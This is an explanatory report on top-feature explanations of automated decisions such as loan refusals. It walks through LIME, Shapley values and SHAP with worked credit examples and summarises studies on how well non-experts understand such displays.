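# Explaining AI decisions to non-experts by showing the top features, and testing those explanations

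## What a top-feature display is

A top-feature display explains one automated decision by listing only the few pieces of information that counted most. Lenders use such lists in refusal letters, and some medical software marks the parts of a scan that mattered most to its result. The people who read these displays usually know little about machine learning, and the full calculation would be far too long for them to follow.

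Suppose a bank refuses a loan in a letter that gives the applicant two reasons: a missed payment in the past year and a high credit card balance. The bank used a model, a program that has learned from the records of past borrowers how to turn an application into a number, called the score. Each piece of information the model uses is a feature. The bank approves applications that score at least 60 out of 100, and this applicant scored 41.

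To get from the score to the two reasons, the bank needs a reference, a case to compare the applicant with. Here it is a typical approved applicant, who scores 70. A method of calculation then divides the gap of 29 points among the features, and the share that falls to a feature is its contribution. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Feature | This applicant | Reference | Contribution |
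|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | 1 | 0 | −14 |
| Card balance as a share of the limit | 85% | 30% | −10 |
| Age of oldest account | 3 years | 9 years | −4 |
| Recent applications for credit | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Yearly income | $58,000 | $52,000 | +2 |

The bank sorts the features by contribution and keeps the top k, where k is 2 in this letter. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call this the top-k rule and describe it as the most common way to turn a full set of contributions into a short list.

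Real letters look much the same. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes a template refusal letter, *Sample Form C-3* (2022), for lenders that use credit scoring. It explains that the system gives a numerical value to each item of information, and it lists four reasons why the applicant did not score well "compared with other applicants": insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on the credit report. Here, k is 4 and the reference is other applicants. The form has no place for the contributions, so the applicant doesn't learn how much each item counted.

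### One decision, not the whole model

The list in the loan letter applies only to one applicant's decision. The same bank might refuse another applicant who has never missed a payment, and that applicant's letter might list a short credit history and too many recent applications. Neither letter describes how the model treats applicants in general.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, an early and influential method that explains a complex model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour around a single case. They pointed out that a feature can matter a great deal across all cases but hardly at all in one of them, or the reverse. They also distinguished trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to use it on new cases. A display for one decision is relevant to the first kind of trust. To help users judge the model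 as a whole, they proposed showing a varied set of explained cases.

### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert here is anyone without training in how models work. Such people vary widely and want different things. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sorted the people around a machine-learning system into six roles. In one of their examples, a loan application, the applicant is the "decision-subject", the person the decision affects. The bank's customer-facing staff are "operators", who enter the application and receive the output. More senior staff, who decide what the bank does with a given output, are "executors". The developers are "creators", past borrowers whose records are in the training data are "data-subjects", and regulators or ombudsmen are "examiners".

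The non-experts who see top-feature displays are mainly applicants and other customers, and front-line staff. An applicant wants to know why the bank refused, and perhaps how to challenge the refusal or avoid another. Staff need to check that they entered the right information and answer questions about the result. A developer wants to find faults and improve the model, and can use far more detail. These aims can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system well will game it.

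A role is only a rough guide to what someone knows. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for conflating people's expertise with what they need from the system. A loan officer may know lending well but nothing about models. A software developer who is refused a loan has the needs of an applicant.

### Legibility, faithfulness and plausibility

Three properties of a display are easy to confuse, and most of the trouble with these lists comes from confusing them.

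*Legibility* is how well the intended users can read the display and correctly state what it means. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the display describes what the model did with this input. *Plausibility* is how sensible the display looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, and they named readability as another separate quality.

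The refused loan shows how far the three can separate. Assume throughout that the table above is a correct account of the model.

- **Legible only.** The letter gives as reasons that the applicant's surname has seven letters and that the application arrived on a Tuesday. Anyone can read this and repeat it correctly. The model used neither fact, and no one would find them sensible grounds for refusing a loan.
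- **Faithful only.** The letter prints "DLQ_12M: −14; UTIL_R: −10". Both entries are correct. The applicant has no idea what they mean and sees nothing in them that resembles a reason.
- **Plausible only.** The letter cites "an affordability profile outside our current lending parameters". It sounds like the sort of thing a bank would write, and many applicants would accept it. Few could explain what it means, and the model calculated no such thing.

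Pairs of properties matter more in practice. Suppose the letter gives a low income and a short time in the current job as the reasons for the decision. The applicant understands this explanation and finds it reasonable, but it is false, because income raised the score by two points. The applicant might spend a year looking for better-paid work without reducing the card balance. Jacovi and Goldberg use a more serious case, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

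A display that is legible and faithful but looks absurd can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to sort newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it correctly sorted 94% of the messages held back for testing. Yet for one message, the words that counted most included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, so the model had learned an accidental pattern in the data. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%, against 69.0% for a version trained without many of the misleading words. The absurd-looking list had pointed to a real fault in the model, which a designer would have hidden by making the list look more sensible.

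Faithfulness is also different from whether the decision was right. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, separates "explanation accuracy" from "decision accuracy". If the missed payment was a clerical error at the credit bureau, a letter that names it is faithful, but the refusal is still a mistake. Because the letter is faithful, the applicant can find the error and dispute it.

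Nobody can judge faithfulness by looking at the display. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. They add that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. The two reasons in the loan letter, for example, account for 24 of the 31 points that the applicant lost.

Testers can measure legibility by asking people questions about the display, and the results are often worse than designers would hope. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports an online study with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI, using decisions about raising a credit-card limit. One group of 54 saw a chart of feature contributions with a brief note on what it showed. They had to name the two factors with the biggest impact on an applicant's score and say whether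 a given factor had pushed the score up or down. They got 67.6% of these answers right, even though the chart contained the information.

The chart could not answer other questions, such as whether the score would rise if a feature rose, what the applicant should change to reach a score of 50, or whether a factor was the most important one for every applicant. The correct response to these was "cannot tell from this explanation", which the group chose only 28.7% of the time. Reluctance to pick such an option in a survey may explain part of this. But in the nine interviews that Xuan and colleagues held beforehand, people also drew conclusions that the chart didn't support. Four of the nine took a feature's current contribution as a guide to which way the feature should move. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and should go up.

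Readers are unlikely to make that mistake with a card balance, since people know that more debt is bad, but they can easily make it with a feature like "number of accounts". Even the plain loan letter can lead an applicant to conclude, wrongly, that paying off the cards will bring approval. If the model responded exactly as the table suggests, bringing the balance down to the reference level would raise the score from 41 to 51, still nine points short. To understand the display, readers therefore also need to know what it doesn't tell them.

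The three properties can increase together. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes language models trained to write out their reasoning more faithfully. A second model, used as a grader, also rated the reasoning from the version trained only for faithfulness as slightly easier to follow, by 1.5 points on average. Because this result comes from a model grading written reasoning, it is only weak evidence about people reading feature lists.

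Research papers often use other names for these ideas. Phillips and colleagues call an explanation "meaningful" when its intended recipient understands it. *B-cos LM* (2025), a paper on making language models easier to explain, uses "human interpretability" for roughly what this report calls legibility and "human agreement" for something close to plausibility. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses "plausibility" for explanations that look both coherent and understandable, which combines two of the three properties. It helps to check what a study measured before relying on the word in its title.

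### Why the list is short

The list can include every feature the model uses. The bank could print all five rows of the table, and the list for a model with 300 features could fill several pages. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the original reason for shortening it, which is that no user can be expected to understand a prediction based on hundreds or thousands of features, even if every weight is shown. How much detail people can handle depends on the audience. Specialists may be able to understand a small Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, whereas laypeople "may be more comfortable with a small number of weighted features".

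They presented that as a guess, and it was a sensible one. They fixed k in advance for each experiment, suggested that it could be as large as the user can handle, and left the comparison of different lengths to later work. Crowd workers choosing between two text classifiers saw six words per explanation, and those looking for misleading words saw ten. So the paper that did much to establish the short list contains no evidence that six words are better than three or twelve.

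### Where such displays appear

Credit is the oldest and most regulated use of top-feature displays. US lenders must give their principal reasons when they refuse an application, and the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* supplies a checklist of possible reasons. The items closest to the loan example are "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income". Risk scores come with similar lists, and the CFPB's sample letter has a separate space for the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, a number the lender gets from a credit bureau.

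With text, the display usually highlights words. In the most common version, according to Sun, a method gives each word or word fragment an importance score. In her example, a model checks a factual claim against a piece of evidence, and the top words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". With images, the features are patches or regions. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2026), proposes a way to assess the heatmaps that some AI imaging devices lay over a medical scan, with separate criteria for plausibility, fidelity to the model and usefulness.

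A newer kind of display lists a language model's internal features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that researchers have given short labels. Unlike a missed payment, these patterns are not inputs that a user could recognise, so the user has to rely on the labels, which are another possible source of error.

Feature lists are still commonly used. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, and 70.6% had used one that scores features. The sample is small, and people who liked the methods may have been more likely to reply. Even so, 44.1% reported difficulty explaining the results to end users, and the same share did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

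### The order of work

The builder of a display first chooses a method and a reference, and uses them to calculate the contributions. The builder then decides which features to show and how to word them, for example by changing "UTIL_R" to "high balance on your credit cards". Next, the builder tries the display on a few hand-picked cases to catch obvious faults before anyone else sees it. The builder then tests it with the intended users to find out what they understand and whether they make better decisions. Finally, the builder tests the display against the model, for instance by changing the listed features and checking how the score responds. If any stage fails, the builder may have to return to an earlier one.

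Many teams skip the later stages. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only 11.8% had run a user study, and 23.5% had either assumed faithfulness or not checked it. They also had a language model go through 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a user study.

Neither kind of test can replace the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with the tool because they would trust the better-looking explanations, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

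## Calculating how much each feature contributed

The easiest model to explain adds up a separate amount for each feature. Suppose the loan letter is based on such a score, and each recent application for credit subtracts one point. The refused applicant made four applications and the typical approved applicant made one, so this feature contributes −1 × (4 − 1) = −3 points, as in the table. If every $3,000 of income adds a point, earning $6,000 more than the typical approved applicant contributes +2.

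In an additive model, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference's value. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, starts from this rule ("adverse action" is the legal term for a refusal and similar decisions). Even a feature with a large weight contributes nothing if the applicant matches the reference on it. If a feature's effect follows a curve instead of a straight line, its contribution is the height of the curve at the applicant's value minus its height at the reference's value. In both cases, the bank only has to choose the reference.

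### When features act together

Most modern models are not additive because they contain interactions, which are effects that two or more features have together but none has alone. The bank has to decide how to divide each of these effects among the features involved.

A smaller model with invented numbers shows the problem. It produces a risk score, so here a higher number is worse. The reference applicant has no missed payments, a low card balance and a long credit history, and scores 0. A missed payment adds 3 and a high card balance adds 1. A short history adds nothing by itself, but a high balance and a short history together add a further 2. The refused applicant has all three and scores 3 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 6.

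Three of the six points clearly belong to the missed payment and one to the high balance. The other two could go to the balance, since a short history is harmless without a high balance, or to the history, since a high balance is much less serious without a short history. The bank could also split them. The model only turns applications into scores, so a method for calculating contributions needs its own rule for dividing these points.

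### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

LIME fits a simple additive model around a case and uses the model's weights as the features' contributions. The method has five steps.

1. **Describe the case in readable yes/no features.** The model itself may work on long strings of numbers that nobody could read. For text, LIME uses the presence or absence of each word. For an image, it uses patches of similar neighbouring pixels, each either left as it was or greyed out. In a table such as a loan application, "yes" means the applicant's own value and "no" means a replacement. According to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method and its variants, the replacement can be a random draw from a suitable distribution or a fixed reference value.
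2. **Make random perturbations.** LIME switches off a random selection of the features, runs the model on the altered case and records the output. It does this many times.
3. **Weight each altered case by closeness.** The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original case and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. An unaltered copy has a weight of 1.
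4. **Define the error to minimise.** For each altered case, LIME takes the gap between the real model's output and the simple model's output, squares it and multiplies it by the closeness weight. The total is the weighted squared loss, and a good simple model makes it small.
5. **Select k features and fit their weights.** LIME uses Lasso, a form of regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of weak features to exactly zero. As the penalty relaxes, features enter the simple model, and LIME keeps the first k. It then fits the weights again with those features alone, this time without the penalty.

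The last step requires the builder to choose k before the calculation. Going from three reasons to four means fitting the simple model again, which can change the calculated contributions.

The kernel width matters too, as the risk score shows. Suppose LIME uses each of the eight possible combinations of the three features once, counts D² as the number of features switched off, and keeps all three features. The best-fitting weights are then:

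| Kernel width | Missed payment | High balance | Short history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| σ = 1 | 3 | 2.46 | 1.46 | 6.92 |
| Very narrow | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

With a very narrow kernel, almost the only altered cases that count are those with a single feature switched off. Removing the high balance alone lowers the score by 3, and removing the short history alone lowers it by 2. The two shared points are therefore counted twice, and the contributions add up to 8 although the applicant is only 6 points above the reference. The contributions correctly describe what happens close to the applicant, but they will mislead a reader who takes them as shares of the score.

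Researchers have not agreed on how to set the width. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a strongly curved model calls for a narrow kernel, but that it is hard to choose a sensible value without knowing the model's shape. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that tuning is especially hard with many features, and that the usual sampling method ignores the links between features. Both report that LIME can give different results when run twice on the same case, because the perturbations are random. Ribeiro and colleagues had called the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but later experience has not supported that claim.

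They were more cautious about two other limits. First, yes/no features may be unable to express what the model does. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no patch of the image can explain the label. Second, if the model curves sharply even close to the case, no additive model will fit it well. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the perturbed cases and showing users the result. The builder already has the data for this check and should at least run it, even if customers never see the result.

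Nair and colleagues point out that a refused loan applicant and the approved reference may be far apart, so a simple model that fits well around one may not describe the gap between them.

### Shapley values: averaging over every order

Shapley values divide the whole difference in score between the case and the reference among the features. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in game theory in 1953 to divide what a group of players earn together. Here the features are the players, and the score difference is what they earn.

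The calculation starts from the reference and changes the features, one at a time, to the applicant's values. Each feature gets credit for the change in the score at its turn. A feature's turn affects its credit, so the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average. With three features there are six orders:

| Order of changes | Missed payment | High balance | Short history | Total |
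|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, balance, history | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Payment, history, balance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Balance, payment, history | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Balance, history, payment | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| History, payment, balance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| History, balance, payment | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| **Average** | **3** | **2** | **1** | **6** |

The extra 2 points go to whichever of the two interacting features is added later. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 1 extra point.

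The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and d is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's values. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

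For the high balance there are four such sets. It adds 1 when it joins the empty set (weight 1/3), 1 when it joins the set containing only the missed payment (weight 1/6), 3 when it joins the set containing only the short history (weight 1/6), and 3 when it joins the set containing both (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is 2.

The credits in every row of the table add up to 6, so their averages do too. Shapley contributions always sum to the difference between the score and the reference score. The rule has three other properties: a feature that never changes the score gets zero, two features that play identical roles get equal shares, and if two models' scores are added together, each feature's contribution to the total is the sum of its contributions to the two models. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties.

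That proof is the main argument for the method, but it is easy to overinterpret. The two shared points are split equally because the method must treat the features alike, and the builder could not have discovered that split by inspecting the model. A longer history would lower the score by 2 if the balance stayed high, and would make no difference if the applicant had already paid down the cards, so the short history's contribution of 1 is not the amount by which a longer history would lower the score.

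### How the reference changes the list

Suppose the bank compares the same applicant with a different approved customer, one with a high card balance and a long history. This customer scores 1, so the gap to explain is 5. Both have the same balance, so it contributes nothing. The missed payment adds 3 and the short history adds 2, whichever changes first, so those are their contributions.

With k = 2, the first letter gave a missed payment and a high card balance as the reasons. The second would give a missed payment and a short credit history. The model, the applicant and the method are all the same, and both lists are correct. Four possible references, none with a missed payment, give these results:

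| Reference customer | Reference score | Missed payment | High balance | Short history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low balance, long history | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| High balance, long history | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Low balance, short history | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| High balance, short history | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A builder can use this effect deliberately. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests that a refused applicant may be better served by a reference who matches them on anything they cannot change, such as age. The list then contains only things the applicant can act on. But age will never appear on it, however heavily the model relies on age, so the list would be useless to someone checking the model for age discrimination. Which reference suits a credit refusal also depends on the law, which a later section covers.

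### Baseline Shapley and SHAP

The calculation so far uses one reference case. Sundararajan and Najmi call this version Baseline Shapley. Nair and colleagues applied it to a credit-card model with ten features, trained on simulated records of 50,000 customers. They built the reference from the 75th percentile of each feature. The model predicted a 1.6% chance of default for the reference and 29.4% for one refused applicant. The age of the applicant's oldest credit account explained 59.5% of the gap, and the number of credit inquiries in the past 12 months explained 31.2%.

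They divided the gap in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default) because models of this kind usually work on that scale. The choice of scale affects the result because effects that simply add up in log-odds interact when measured in percentage points, and the method then has to divide the interactions as well.

SHAP, the best-known method in this family, replaces the single reference with an average over data. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined its contributions as the steps from the model's average prediction to its prediction for this case, so they add up to the score minus the average score. If the average covers all applicants, the list explains why this person's score differs from the average applicant's, and the bank may or may not approve an average applicant.

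One way to calculate such an average is to run Baseline Shapley against many reference cases and average the results. With just the first two customers in the table above as reference cases, the missed payment gets 3, the balance gets (2 + 0) / 2 = 1 and the history gets (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5. These sum to 5.5, which is the applicant's 6 minus the average reference score of 0.5. The short history now ranks above the high balance, so the makeup of the data can also change the top two features.

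#### What it means for a feature to be absent

Methods that share the name "SHAP" also differ in how they handle features treated as unknown. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. To find the score when only the card balance is known, one averages the model's predictions over people with that balance, whose other features tend to be typical of it. The alternative, which researchers call the interventional version, keeps the applicant's balance and fills in every other feature from the reference data, whether or not the values fit together. Lundberg and Lee used this version as an approximation, which is exact when the features are independent.

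When features are linked, the two versions can give very different results. Suppose a model uses only the card balance, but in the bank's records the people with high balances are exactly the people with short histories. Knowing the history then reveals the balance, so the conditional version gives the history half the credit, although the model ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in real data. They trained a model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten features, and it gave seven of them no weight. The conditional method still assigned contributions to those seven, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

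The interventional version's weakness is that it can create impossible people, such as someone with four missed payments in the past year and none in the past two years. The training data contains no one like that, so the model's score for such a person is highly unreliable, but it is still used to calculate the contributions. Nair and colleagues address this by treating closely linked features as one. When they combined the applicant's two counts of credit inquiries, the pair accounted for 36.2% of the gap.

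Recent papers differ on which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, and notes that the builder usually has to estimate how the features vary together because the true pattern is unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (July 2026), recommends the interventional version as the default for tabular data, with the conditional version as a supplement where features are structurally linked. The interventional version is better suited to a display meant to tell people what the model did, because it assigns no contribution to a feature that the model ignores.

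### The choices behind every method

Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and they trace the differences between methods to five choices. These include the reference, the meaning of an absent feature, and the set of perturbations that counts as "nearby", which matters most for LIME.

The other two kinds of method apply mainly to neural networks. One kind passes the score back through the layers of the network and needs a rule for what each layer must preserve. The other follows a path from the reference to the case. Integrated Gradients, the best known of this kind, moves all the features together in small steps, whereas a Shapley calculation switches them one at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that adds two numbers and cubes the result. If the reference is 0 and 0 and the case is 5 and 1, the output rises from 0 to 216. The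 Shapley calculation attributes 170 of this to the first number and 46 to the second, while Integrated Gradients attributes 180 and 36.

When two methods give a customer different top features, neither is necessarily broken. Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and reference, and treat absent features in the same way. The next step is to measure the sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks is worth reporting as a real disagreement.

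### What each method costs

A Shapley calculation needs the model's score for every combination of features, and each added feature doubles the number of combinations. Ten features need 1,024 scores and twenty need about a million, which Nair and colleagues consider roughly the practical limit. Beyond that, the builder has to group features, sample the combinations or use a shortcut that suits the type of model.

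Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations. It fits an additive model much as LIME does, but its closeness weights produce exact Shapley values when the calculation includes every combination. The weights force the simple model to match the real one both at the case itself and when every feature is absent, so the contributions always add up to the difference between those two predictions. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly for models made of many trees, which are common in lending.

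| Method | Work for one decision | Can a rerun change the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | One multiplication per feature | No |
| LIME | One model run per perturbed case, often thousands | Yes |
| Baseline Shapley, all combinations | 1,024 model runs for 10 features, about a million for 20 | No |
| Kernel SHAP | Combinations × reference cases, such as 1,024 × 100 | Yes, if it samples either one |
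| TreeSHAP | Grows with the number of trees, their leaves and the square of their depth | No, if the reference data stay the same |

The time needed to explain a prediction depends heavily on the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 perturbed cases, but about ten minutes for one prediction from a large image network. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kernel SHAP took about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit cases, or roughly ten seconds each.

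### Settings to fix and record

Hwang and colleagues also measured how much the results change from run to run. They ran the calculation five times for the same model and applicant, drawing a new random set of 100 reference cases each time. For a neural network on a credit dataset with ten features, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. An applicant could get a different main reason for refusal if the bank ran the software again. The results varied much less on two other datasets, where the usual top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs.

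The choice of reference affects the result here too, but the reference is now chosen at random. The ranking varies most when several features have similar contributions, because a small change can then reorder them. Summarising the reference data as a few typical cases made the runs agree much better, but often on a different top three from the one calculated with the full training data. On the same credit data, the two differed by more than the study's threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

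Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, makes a list reproducible, which the bank needs if a customer complains a year later. It doesn't make the list more accurate, since another seed might have put a different reason first. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the calculation several times and reporting how much the rankings vary. A lender with ten features can more simply choose one reference case deliberately and calculate all 1,024 combinations. This removes the randomness, but the bank still has to defend its choice of reference case.

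Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting contributions. It is a proposal for researchers, but its items on calculation also suit a builder's records. For each display, the builder should fix and write down:

- the version of the model, and the output the contributions explain (a probability, log-odds or points);
- what counts as one feature, including any grouping;
- the reference case, or the exact reference data and how many cases they contain;
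- how the method fills in absent features;
- the method and software version, with the number of samples and the random seed if there are any;
- for LIME, also the kernel width, the distance measure and k.

Their example is a few lines long and covers a credit-risk model made of decision trees. The output is the probability of default, the features are the dataset's 14 columns, and the reference is 1,000 training records. The method is exact interventional TreeSHAP. The example includes a warning that income and the ratio of debt to income are correlated at 0.71, so the contributions may understate the two features' joint effect.

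## Choosing, grouping and wording the features to show

The calculation produces a contribution for every feature, labelled with whatever name the database uses. The builder still has to make several decisions to turn this into a few lines for a loan applicant. Experiments support some of the usual choices, but others are mostly habit.

### Which features people understand

Most people know what "income" means in a refusal letter, but few could say what a "character score" is. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire to measure how well people understand a feature. People rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with eight statements about a numerical feature or nine about a categorical one, such as type of loan. Most of the statements are about the feature itself, for example "I know what this feature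 measures". The last three are about whether the feature should be used to predict the outcome, whether it is important and whether its influence is fair.

The researchers revised their first draft with six experts, five laypeople and 89 pilot respondents. They then asked 1,440 people to rate three features each, out of nine from hiring, medicine and lending, including a personality score, tumour stage and debt. They used half of the ratings to find which statements people answer in similar ways. The statements fell into two groups, one about understanding the feature and one about accepting its link to the outcome. The other half of the ratings confirmed this grouping, and a version with one overall factor fitted the data much worse.

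This kind of validation shows that the statements belong together. But people are rating their own understanding, so a high rating doesn't show that they can explain the feature correctly. An earlier draft of the scale also covered whether people knew how a change in the feature would affect the outcome. It is unfortunate that the final scale leaves this out, since readers of contribution charts often get it wrong.

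The three statements about the outcome measure plausibility more than legibility. Someone may know what "age" means and still object to a lender using it, which would lower the feature's average rating. Builders who use the scale should therefore report its two parts separately.

### Choosing clearer inputs for the model

A builder who is still designing the model can use such ratings to choose its features. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Improving Explanations* on two public datasets, one about phone customers who might leave and one that predicts smoking from body measurements. From the ten most informative features in each dataset, they kept the five that people had rated clearest. For comparison, they trained models on the five most informative features, regardless of clarity. In this table, difficulty runs from 1 (clearest) to 5, and accuracy is the average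 of the accuracies for the two possible outcomes.

| Data and model | Accuracy: most informative five | Accuracy: clearer five | Mean difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone customers, decision tree | 74.6% | 73.1% | 2.15 → 1.84 |
| Phone customers, random forest | 75.1% | 75.3% | 2.06 → 1.76 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.1% | 75.6% | 2.56 → 2.20 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.7% | 75.5% | 2.56 → 2.20 |

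The clearer models lost at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, but the gain in clarity was also modest. In the smoking models, waist size, fasting blood sugar and LDL replaced triglyceride and two liver-enzyme readings. The explanations still gave LDL, a type of cholesterol, only as an abbreviation. Only 54 people gave usable ratings, about 13 or 14 per feature, and the study did not test the new explanations on readers.

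Surprisingly, people rated hearing in the left ear as the most difficult feature in the smoking data, and whether the customer had a partner as the most difficult in the phone data. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that people understood hearing well enough but did not know the scale used to record it. A low rating may therefore mean that the label needs a unit or a key, and the builder should try adding one before dropping the feature.

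Once the model is fixed, the builder can no longer drop a feature for being obscure, because the list would then be unfaithful.

### Grouping fields that belong together

A model's input data often has several fields for one idea. A credit file may hold a card's balance, its limit and its utilisation (the balance divided by the limit). Listing all three would fill most of a short list with a single fact. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) calls the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". These can be raw features or broader ideas, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases.

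In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) sort the 15 fields of their simulated credit files into six groups: card borrowing, late payments, age of the file, recent credit-seeking, instalment loans and public records. They calculate a group's contribution by switching all its fields at once from the reference case's values to the applicant's. This avoids impossible combinations of values within a group and needs only 64 model runs per reference case, compared with 32,768 for 15 separate fields.

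Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a group's Shapley value does not in general equal the sum of its members' values, so calculating contributions field by field with standard software and adding them up can give the wrong value for the group. Suppose a missed payment adds 1 point to a risk score. A high balance and a low limit add nothing, alone or together, but the three features in combination add another 6, so an applicant with all three scores 7. The balance and the limit get 2 points each when calculated separately, for a total of 4, but 3 points when calculated as one group.

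If the three fields are separate players, each gets 2 of the 6 shared points. If balance and limit form one player, each of the two players gets 3.

| Method | Missed payment | Card borrowing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field by field, then added | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 7 |
| Calculated as a group | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 | 7 |

The main reason for the refusal changes from card borrowing to the missed payment. Both results follow Shapley's rule and differ only in what counts as a player. They would agree if no interaction involved more than two fields, but models made of deep trees can contain interactions among three or more. The builder therefore needs to choose the groups before calculating anything.

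Grouping also loses information. An applicant who sees a large contribution from card borrowing can't tell whether the balance is too high or the limit too low, as Sudjianto and Burakov note, and the two call for different responses. Fields that push in opposite directions can also cancel out, and the group then drops off the list even though the model relied on both. Printing the applicant's actual balance and limit under the group's name helps with the first problem but not the second.

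Categories need grouping too, because software often splits them into yes/no fields. One sentence that Rossberg and colleagues generated gave a two-year contract as a reason a customer would probably stay, and not having a month-to-month contract as a reason against that prediction. The model had separate fields for the two facts, but the customer has only one contract, so the sentence seems to contradict itself. The researchers warn that merging such fields reduces faithfulness. That loss seems acceptable when the explanation is for a customer, since the merged figure still gives the net effect of their contract.

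### How many features to show

Readers can look back at a printed list, so the limits of working memory are a weak reason to keep it short. One common argument for short lists is that people can hold only about seven items in working memory, as the psychologist George Miller argued in 1956.

Two related sets of experiments varied the length of explanations. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 online workers for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, and Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, a subject nobody knew about beforehand, and checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. In the later experiments, participants also made recommendations themselves and said whether changing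 a fact would alter the answer.

In experiments by Narayanan and colleagues, and later ones by Lage and colleagues, people used explanations of two to ten lines. Each extra line added three to four seconds to the response time in the earlier experiments and about one second in the later ones. People also liked longer explanations less. Accuracy fell slightly with length in the earlier experiments and showed no clear trend in the later ones. Each new concept that an explanation defined and then used added more time than an extra line, roughly five to eight seconds in the earlier experiments and six in the later ones. If this carries over to feature lists, replacing an unfamiliar term will help readers more than cutting a line.

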